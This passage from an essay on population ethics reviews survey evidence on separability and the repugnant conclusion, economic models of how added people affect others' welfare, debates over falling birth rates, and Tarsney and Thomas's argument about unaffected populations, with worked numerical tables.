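No published survey seems to have tested separability directly. In the closest experiment, 369 people rated adding one person to either an empty world or a world of 10 billion people at zero. Adding someone at 100 scored 5.64 in the empty world and 4.74 in the populated one. Adding someone at −100 scored 2.38 in the empty world and 3.14 in the populated one.

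Caviola and colleagues note that these ratings might reflect a concern for average happiness, because one person determines the average in an empty world and barely changes it in a full one. But separability is only about which outcome is better, and participants thought that adding a happy person improved both worlds. They may have rated the addition lower in the full world only because one person in 10 billion looks like a small change.

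Combining two experiments gives stronger evidence against separability. On average, people judged that adding a miserable person makes an empty world worse, but that adding a thousand people at −90 is an improvement when another thousand live at −100. No separable ranking fits both judgements unless people would also think it good to add people at −90 to an empty world, which is hard to believe. However, different people answered the two questions, and those who judged the unhappy civilisations said, when asked in general terms, that it is bad to add unhappy people even if they are less unhappy than the average (3.31). They may therefore have been comparing the two civilisations as wholes, without noticing what this implied about adding the extra thousand.

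A direct test would ask participants to compare A with A+, first alone and then with the same third group added to both. The third group would have a welfare level of 20 in one version and 90 in another. Participants whose preference reversed would violate separability. Placing the third group in ancient Egypt in some versions and next door in others would show whether participants object to ignoring all unaffected people or only unaffected neighbours.

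### When newcomers compete for resources

The most recent study is Allanson and Robson's *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics* (2024), published in *Social Choice and Welfare* in 2026 as *Experimental estimation of preferences on population health ethics*. In it, 115 British adults divided a budget between two groups, and the division determined each group's health on a scale from 0 to 100. In 12 of the 22 rounds, one group did not yet exist, and participants could either create it and share the budget with it or spend everything on the existing group. They created the second group in 769 of 1,380 decisions, about 56 per cent. Six participants never did so and 19 always did.

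Allanson and Robson then estimated each person's values, assuming that people score an outcome by

W = N^β × (h − τ)

Here N is the number of people, τ is a critical level, and h is the level of health that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. Inequality makes h lower than the average. β = 1 means the person cares about the total, and β = 0 the average. The model fitted the choices of 79 people better than random guessing would. Of these, 63.3 per cent came out as maximising total welfare and 21.5 per cent as maximising average welfare, and 54.4 per cent had a critical level above zero.

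Most of these "total" maximisers would reject the total view, even though this result looks like much more support for it than the American experiments found. Their estimated aversion to inequality is so strong that h usually stays close to the health of the worst off. For someone with the median aversion, β = 1, and no critical level, adding a hundred people at 35 to a hundred at 80 lowers the score from 8,000 to about 7,160, but adding them to a hundred at 20 raises it from 2,000 to about 4,090. Such a person doesn't accept separability either, though this follows partly from the formula, which allows a separable ranking only if the person is indifferent to inequality.

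The estimates for individuals are also fragile, because each person's β, τ and amount of random error come from twelve yes-or-no decisions. Allanson and Robson use them to predict that 53 per cent of the 79 participants would reject the repugnant conclusion, but they didn't ask participants about it. The prediction also assumes that the extra people live at 1, on a scale where 0 is the worst health imaginable, so refusing to create them is little evidence of how people judge lives barely worth living.

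### What respondents may have had in mind

Mere addition by definition affects nobody else, but respondents may not have believed this. Caviola and colleagues told 789 people that two civilisations had no problems with resources or crowding and had several Earth-like planets available. Respondents still preferred a billion people living in bliss to 10 billion (3.71), and several mentioned overcrowding in their comments. They also preferred the smaller population when everyone's life was neutral (3.48), so they partly disliked size itself. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, the researchers' forum post about the study, reported that it is very hard to get people to consider only the created person and not the parents or society.

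Many people also misread the scale. In the experiment that compared 1,000 people at 100 with larger populations, 159 of the 622 people recruited failed a question about what zero meant. Of those, 96 thought it meant extreme unhappiness, so a life at 10 would have sounded dreadful to them. The researchers excluded everyone who failed and found the same pattern with and without them, but others may have passed the question and still pictured a low positive number as a bad life.

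Respondents also had trouble with large totals. Only 47 per cent of those who compared 4,000 people at 60 with 6,000 at 40 recognised that the totals were equal. Over a third gave the total as 60 or 40, without multiplying by the number of people. Those who calculated correctly had the same preferences as the rest, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the preference for higher averages. But the errors suggest that few respondents were weighing totals.

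Reinstein, in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, calls the work a strong start that needs follow-up. Stijn Bruers, an evaluator quoted in the post, was only weakly confident that people reject neutrality, because he expects their answers to depend on which other populations they could choose. Wording also mattered in Caviola and colleagues' preliminary studies, where people required more happy people for each unhappy one when they had to press a button to create a population than when they only had to judge its value.

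### Whether popular judgements are evidence

Philosophers already rely on intuitions, usually their own, which is one reason to take these surveys seriously. *Zika, contraception and the non‐identity problem* surveyed the public about choices that change who is born, and argues that public intuitions can counterbalance philosophical reasoning. If the two conflict, philosophers may need to re-examine their arguments. *Reflective Equilibrium* defends a "modestly public" version of the method by which philosophers adjust principles and judgements about cases until the two are consistent.

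Allanson and Robson add two democratic reasons for consulting the public. People pay for institutions such as health services, so their preferences should help guide those institutions, and people who will live with a morally difficult decision should have a say in it. These are good reasons for a government to consult the public, but not for thinking that the public is right about whether A+ is better than A. The added people would also live with the decision, but they can't be surveyed beforehand.

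The case against relying on popular judgements is that people have rarely thought about these questions and answer them inconsistently. Caviola and colleagues warn against drawing moral conclusions directly from their data, citing respondents who preferred to add people living close to the worst suffering imaginable. They suggest using psychology to identify which intuitions come from unreliable thinking. In *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, Caviola and Greene ask the same question about conflicts between utilitarianism and common sense, either of which could be mistaken.

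Finding the source of an intuition doesn't always discredit it, however. We could discount the preference for 1,000 people at 100 if people held it only because they couldn't multiply. But those who calculated correctly in the 4,000 and 6,000 case didn't change their minds, as we would expect if they care about how well lives go and not how many there are.

The surveys are better evidence of what "most of us" believe than of who is right. Parfit can't assume general agreement that A+ is not worse than A. But people who think A+ is worse can't claim public support either, because many of the same respondents welcomed less happy newcomers when the question didn't include numbers.

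## Economic models in which extra people change existing welfare

Some survey respondents who disliked adding people mentioned overcrowding, even though the researchers had told them to assume there was none. In practice, their concern would be reasonable, because new people nearly always make others better or worse off. Real cases are therefore rarely mere additions, and separability helps much less with them because few people's welfare stays the same.

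### What extra people cost others and what they contribute

People need land, housing, energy and tools. If the supply of these is fixed, each extra worker adds less to output than the one before, and everyone's share falls. Economists call an economy Malthusian when this effect dominates. Each person's emissions also slightly damage the climate that everyone shares.

However, people also create things that many others can use at once. Ord (2014), in *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?*, notes that twice as many people need twice as many hammers, but a recorded song takes the same work to write however many people hear it, so it becomes more valuable as the population grows. The same is true of software, inventions and scientific discoveries. Ord grants that the benefits diminish, since researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first and nobody has time for every good film. But a population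 twice as large could instead produce as many ideas as before, with each producer working half the hours.

Larger populations can also spread fixed costs across more people. The Aspen Economic Strategy Group (2026) reports the economist Kevin Kuruc's argument that carbon capture and large-scale renewable energy have high fixed costs, which would take a larger share of income in a smaller economy.

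Kuruc, Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Population Issues in Welfare Economics, Ethics, and Policy Evaluation*, see little reason to think that the world is Malthusian at its current population. They cite strong evidence that population growth causes economic growth, and a theoretical model by Charles Jones in which economic growth stops if the population keeps shrinking. They also cite studies linking slower population growth to fewer new businesses, and larger numbers of retirees to lower average consumption. Most of this evidence is about income and about changes from roughly today's population, so we can learn little from it about the ideal population size.

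### A fixed-resource model

Suppose that n people share 1,000 units of resources equally, so each consumes 1,000/n units. Each person's welfare is the natural logarithm of their consumption, ln(1,000/n). Every doubling of consumption then adds about 0.69 to a person's welfare, and someone who consumes 1 unit has welfare 0, the neutral level.

| People | Consumption each | Welfare each | Total view | Critical level 1 |
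|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2.30 | 230 | 130 |
| 135 | 7.4 | 2.00 | 270 | 135 |
| 368 | 2.7 | 1.00 | 368 | 0 |
| 900 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 95 | −805 |

On the total view, the best population is about 368 people at welfare 1. On a critical-level view with a critical level of 1, it is about 135 people at welfare 2. On the average view, it is one person at welfare 6.91.

When n people share their consumption with one more person, each loses about 1/n of their own consumption, which lowers their welfare by about 1/n. Together they lose about 1 unit of welfare, however many of them there are. Adding the newcomer is therefore an improvement on the total view if the newcomer's welfare would be above 1, and on a view with critical level c if it would be above 1 + c.

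So the total view favours lowering existing people's welfare here. If the population grows from 100 to 368, the original 100 people lose 1.30 each, or 130 in total, while the 268 newcomers add 268. But the total view doesn't favour growth to the point where lives are barely worth living, because 900 people at 0.11 have less total welfare than the original 100. The critical-level view also favours a sacrifice, but a much smaller one of 0.30 each.

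One of the two main assumptions behind this result is that it takes resources just to reach the neutral level. With 1,000 people, all the resources are used up and everyone is at zero. Suppose instead that welfare is the square root of consumption, so that even someone who consumes almost nothing has a life worth living. Total welfare is then 316 for 100 people, 3,162 for 10,000 people, and 10,000 for 100,000 people, each at welfare 0.1. On the total view, it would always be better to add more people. Nobody can live on almost nothing, so the logarithm is more realistic. Even with the logarithm, the best population on the total view depends heavily on how much a neutral life requires. If it took 2 units instead of 1, that population would fall to 184.

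The other assumption is that newcomers produce nothing. Suppose instead that they work and that doubling the population raises output by 41 per cent. A newcomer then lowers the others' total welfare by only about 0.5, and the best population on the total view is about 3,700 people at welfare 0.5. If doubling the population raises output by 87 per cent, the loss is about 0.1, and the best population is 368 billion people at welfare 0.1.

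Making newcomers more productive moves the total view's ideal closer to Z, because each addition lowers the others' welfare by less and so remains worthwhile for longer. No economy would follow such a formula from a hundred people to 368 billion. Still, it shows that Huemer's reassurance depends on how quickly extra people start to crowd each other. He claims that, in practice, under the total view we should stop adding people before lives become barely worth living.

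If newcomers raise output per head, existing people gain from the addition. Dean Spears and Michael Geruso think roughly this would happen if the world avoided a steep fall in population.

### *After the Spike* and its critics

According to Publishers Weekly's review of their book *After the Spike* (2025), Spears and Geruso expect the world's population to peak at about 10 billion within a few decades and then fall precipitously, and they want governments to keep it steady instead. Their main reason, according to Penguin's description of the book, is that poverty, disease and injustice are harder to escape with fewer people. They propose to stabilise the population by easing the burdens on parents and carers.

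Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues (2025), in *Is Less Really More?*, compare a future in which the population shrinks with one in which it stabilises above today's level. By 2200 the two populations differ by billions of people, but global temperature differs by less than a tenth of a degree. Changes in fertility take generations to affect the size of the population, and by then each person should be emitting far less. If humanity can eventually remove large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, it is unclear whether more people would make the world warmer at all. Budolfson and colleagues also estimate that living standards would grow substantially less in the long run with the smaller population, because it would produce fewer new ideas.

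Population changes slowly, which is also a reason to be less alarmed about falling birth rates. Marginal Revolution's *How do declining fertility and climate change interact?* (2025) points out that one can read the same paper as an argument that low fertility will not be a major problem for a long time.

Delacroix, Temmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Why pronatalism fails the planetary health test*, argue on environmental grounds against policies that aim to raise birth rates. They cite United Nations projections that the population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and call fears of collapse "largely bogus". They argue that humanity is already depleting resources and destroying biodiversity, that technology alone can't fix this, and that individual footprints grow as people become richer. They would prefer the population to stabilise and then gradually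 shrink, through education, healthcare and reproductive rights. They think higher taxes on the rich, easier migration and a larger role for older people would make an ageing society manageable.

The two sides disagree less about the projections than it seems, since Delacroix and colleagues mainly describe this century, while Spears and Geruso worry about what happens after the population peaks. Delacroix and colleagues are right that the environment is more than the climate. We can't infer from a result about temperature how much wildlife or fresh water a smaller population would save. But they don't estimate this either, so we can't use their paper to weigh those benefits against the loss of ideas.

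There is some evidence that growing populations can solve environmental problems. In an interview published by WUSF (2025), Spears discussed China, which has made progress on air pollution while its population grew. The interviewer replied that China's carbon emissions are still rising and industry still contaminates its drinking water, and Spears called the country "a story in progress".

Critics also doubt that living standards depend on population size. The Overpopulation Project's *A shrinking population might actually be a good thing* notes that in 1870 half of Americans farmed to feed 38 million people, whereas less than 2 per cent now feed 340 million. That gain came from machines, seeds and fertilisers that somebody had to invent, and the dispute is over whether a shrinking population would keep inventing as quickly. In *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*,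 the economist Weil (2024) rejects the idea that the best birth rate is the one that keeps the population constant.

None of these arguments requires a view about whether it is good to add people who are worse off than others. If Spears and Geruso are right about progress, even someone who cares only about average welfare has a reason to want more people. But if Delacroix and colleagues are right that extra people make existing people worse off, we still have to ask how much the extra people's own lives count.

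### Whether the repugnant conclusion matters for policy

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has warned that the choice between total and average welfare would greatly affect how the world should respond to climate change. In *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology or for Public Policy?*, Budolfson and Spears (2022) reply that the two approaches usually recommend the same policies.

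Governments can't change the size of the population quickly. Because there are so many young people in high-fertility countries, the population would keep growing for decades even if birth rates fell at once to replacement level. Budolfson and Spears calculate that such a fall would leave about 9 billion people in 2050 instead of 10 billion, and cut emissions by only about 10 per cent. No policy could lower fertility that fast, and attempts to do so have often involved coercion.

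Climate change may also affect how many people are born, so the views might imply different amounts of spending on preventing it. Budolfson and Spears think both views would still lead to the same policy. Suppose the harm to average welfare is already enough to justify cutting emissions as fast as is politically possible. The total view also counts the people whom climate change would prevent from existing, but switching to it would not change the policy because no faster cuts are possible.

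Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, describe a policy that would be attractive on all the main views. Improving girls' education in poor countries makes their lives better and leads them to have fewer children. If it also limits climate change, it could allow more good lives in later centuries than it prevents in this one. Total welfare, average welfare and perhaps the welfare of the worst off would all rise. The paper assumes these effects, though, and without the later gains the missing births might be a net loss on the total view.

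Arrhenius and colleagues also acknowledge that views can agree about the best option but disagree about how much worse 95 per cent decarbonisation is than 100 per cent, which a politician needs to know when trading climate policy against healthcare. They expect more disagreement about animals, because the average welfare of a wild species may stay fairly constant while its numbers change.

Economic growth is another source of agreement. Kuruc and colleagues imagine a world where welfare rises every year while the population shrinks. Suppose welfare and population both start at 1, welfare grows by 1 per cent a year, and we count each year's people separately.

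| Population falls by | Welfare grows by | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1% a year | 98 | 1.96 |
| 1.5% a year | 1% a year | 194 | 2.91 |
| 1.5% a year | 0.7% a year | 123 | 1.85 |

Slowing the decline from 2 to 1.5 per cent raises the average as well as the total, because more people live later, when life is better. In the last row, the extra people also slow growth to 0.7 per cent. The total is still higher than in the first row, but the average is lower, so the two views disagree. The two views therefore agree only if the extra people don't harm everyone else too much, which Delacroix and colleagues dispute.

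Budolfson and Spears conclude that, because people in the past were poorer, the average view can favour adding people even when this makes future lives worse. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived at an average welfare of 20, and that 100 billion will live in the future at 60. The overall average is 40. If instead 150 billion people live in the future at 55, the overall average is 41. The average view then ranks the larger future higher, even though every future person who exists either way is worse off in it. This is surprising because people often turn to the average view to protect the quality of future lives.

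Budolfson and Spears prove only that each view prefers some larger and slightly worse-off future, so the views can still disagree about a particular trade. With a critical level of 50, a future with 150 billion people at 55 is worse than one with 100 billion at 60, but 150 billion at 58 would be better. Where recommendations differ, Budolfson and Spears suggest scoring policies with a formula like the one Allanson and Robson fitted, (average welfare − c) × n^α, and reporting which values of c and α support which policy. This is sensible advice for an analyst, but it doesn't tell a government what to do when the answer changes within the plausible range, as it does in the fixed-resource model, where it goes from 368 people to 1.

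Arrhenius and colleagues also propose a theory that follows the total view for populations up to some enormous limit, such as 10⁵⁸ people, and does not rank larger ones. It avoids the repugnant conclusion because it cannot rank a larger population with low welfare above an excellent population close to the limit. But it still ranks 801 billion people at welfare 1 above 10 billion at 80, so it doesn't help someone who finds that ranking repugnant.

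### When enough people are unaffected

The average view and the total view are about as far apart as possible in the fixed-resource model, where nobody else exists. But with enough unaffected people, as Tarsney and Thomas prove, the average view ranks options as a critical-level view would. The reason is simple. If N unaffected people have average welfare a, and we add n people whose welfare sums to T, the new average is

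a + (T − na) / (N + n)

The numerator is the critical-level score of the added people with c = a. If N is huge, the denominator is nearly the same whoever we add, so the option with the highest critical-level score also has the highest average.

This happens in the fixed-resource model. Suppose some unaffected people live elsewhere with an average welfare of 0.5 and use none of the 1,000 units.

| Unaffected people | Best number to add on the average view | Welfare of each added person |
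|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.91 |
| 10 | 23 | 3.77 |
| 100 | 90 | 2.41 |
| 1,000 | 185 | 1.69 |
| 100,000 | 223 | 1.50 |

A critical level of 0.5 also makes 223 people at welfare 1.50 the best choice. If the unaffected people's average welfare were 0, the best number would approach 368, as under the total view.

A small number of unaffected people can change a ranking. The 800 people at 20 reversed the average view's ranking of A and A+, but any number above 200 would have done the same.

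Tarsney and Thomas think the real number of unaffected individuals is vast. They estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, compared with fewer than 10¹⁰ humans alive today. Most were small animals that died young, so their average welfare was probably close to zero and perhaps slightly below it. If so, the average view would in practice count adding nearly any life worth living as an improvement, as the total view does. If members of advanced alien civilisations outnumber these animals, the average could be very high or very low.

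This affects how much existing people should give up so that others can exist. Tarsney and Thomas suppose that 10 billion people now live at welfare 1, and that 10¹⁷ people will live at welfare 2 unless a catastrophe happens, which has a 50% chance. The unaffected people have an average welfare of zero. These figures imply the following sacrifices for a one-in-a-billion reduction in the chance of catastrophe.

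| Unaffected lives | Average view | Total view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0000002% of present welfare | 2% |
| 10¹³ | 0.0004% | 2% |
| 10²⁰ | 2% | 2% |

The result extends to variable-value views, which also come to act like critical-level views, and to several egalitarian theories, which come to act like prioritarian ones. Take a theory that subtracts from total welfare a quarter of the average gap between people, multiplied by the size of the population. If nearly everyone else is at 50, adding a person at w changes the score by about w − 0.5 × |w − 50|. Each extra unit of that person's welfare counts for 1.5 below 50 and 0.5 above it. On this theory, adding someone at 40 is an improvement, even though they are worse off than everyone else.

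Asheim and Zuber's rank-discounted views behave much more strangely, because the weight they give a person shrinks towards zero as more people are worse off than that person. As the unaffected population grows, these views come to give absolute priority to the worse off. If enough people already exist at welfare 100, for example, they imply that adding two people at 99 is better than adding one at 98 and another at 1,000. If the weights instead level off above zero, a rank-discounted view comes to agree with the total view as the unaffected population grows.

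The practical result is weaker if the unaffected population is smaller, for example because simple animals get less weight. Tarsney and Thomas calculate that weighting mammals by lifespan and number of neurons in the cortex still leaves the equivalent of about 10¹³ lives. That is enough for the result to hold in most choices about people alive now, but not in a choice about 10¹⁷ future people (see the middle row of the table). If only humans count, about 10¹¹ have ever lived, so the average view would diverge from the critical-level view when far fewer people are affected. Tarsney and Thomas reply that any one decision also leaves most people alive now close to unaffected, which is plausible for a charity spending a million dollars but not for global climate policy.

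A defender of the average view could instead count only people whom our choices can still influence, which would exclude the dead. Tarsney and Thomas show that agents who do this can work against each other. Suppose Ana chooses between creating one person with welfare 0, who will die before Ben makes his choice, and one person with welfare −1, who will still be alive. Ben then chooses between adding three people at 5 and one at 6.

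- If Ana creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that person and adds the one at 6. Ana, who counts everyone, gets an average of 3.
- If Ana creates the person at −1, Ben adds the three people at 5 to dilute the bad life. Ana gets an average of 3.5.

Ana therefore creates a life worth avoiding. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three people at 5, which gives Ana an average of 3.75 and Ben an average of 5. They hold the same theory and have the same information, and disagree only because Ben no longer counts someone Ana still counts.
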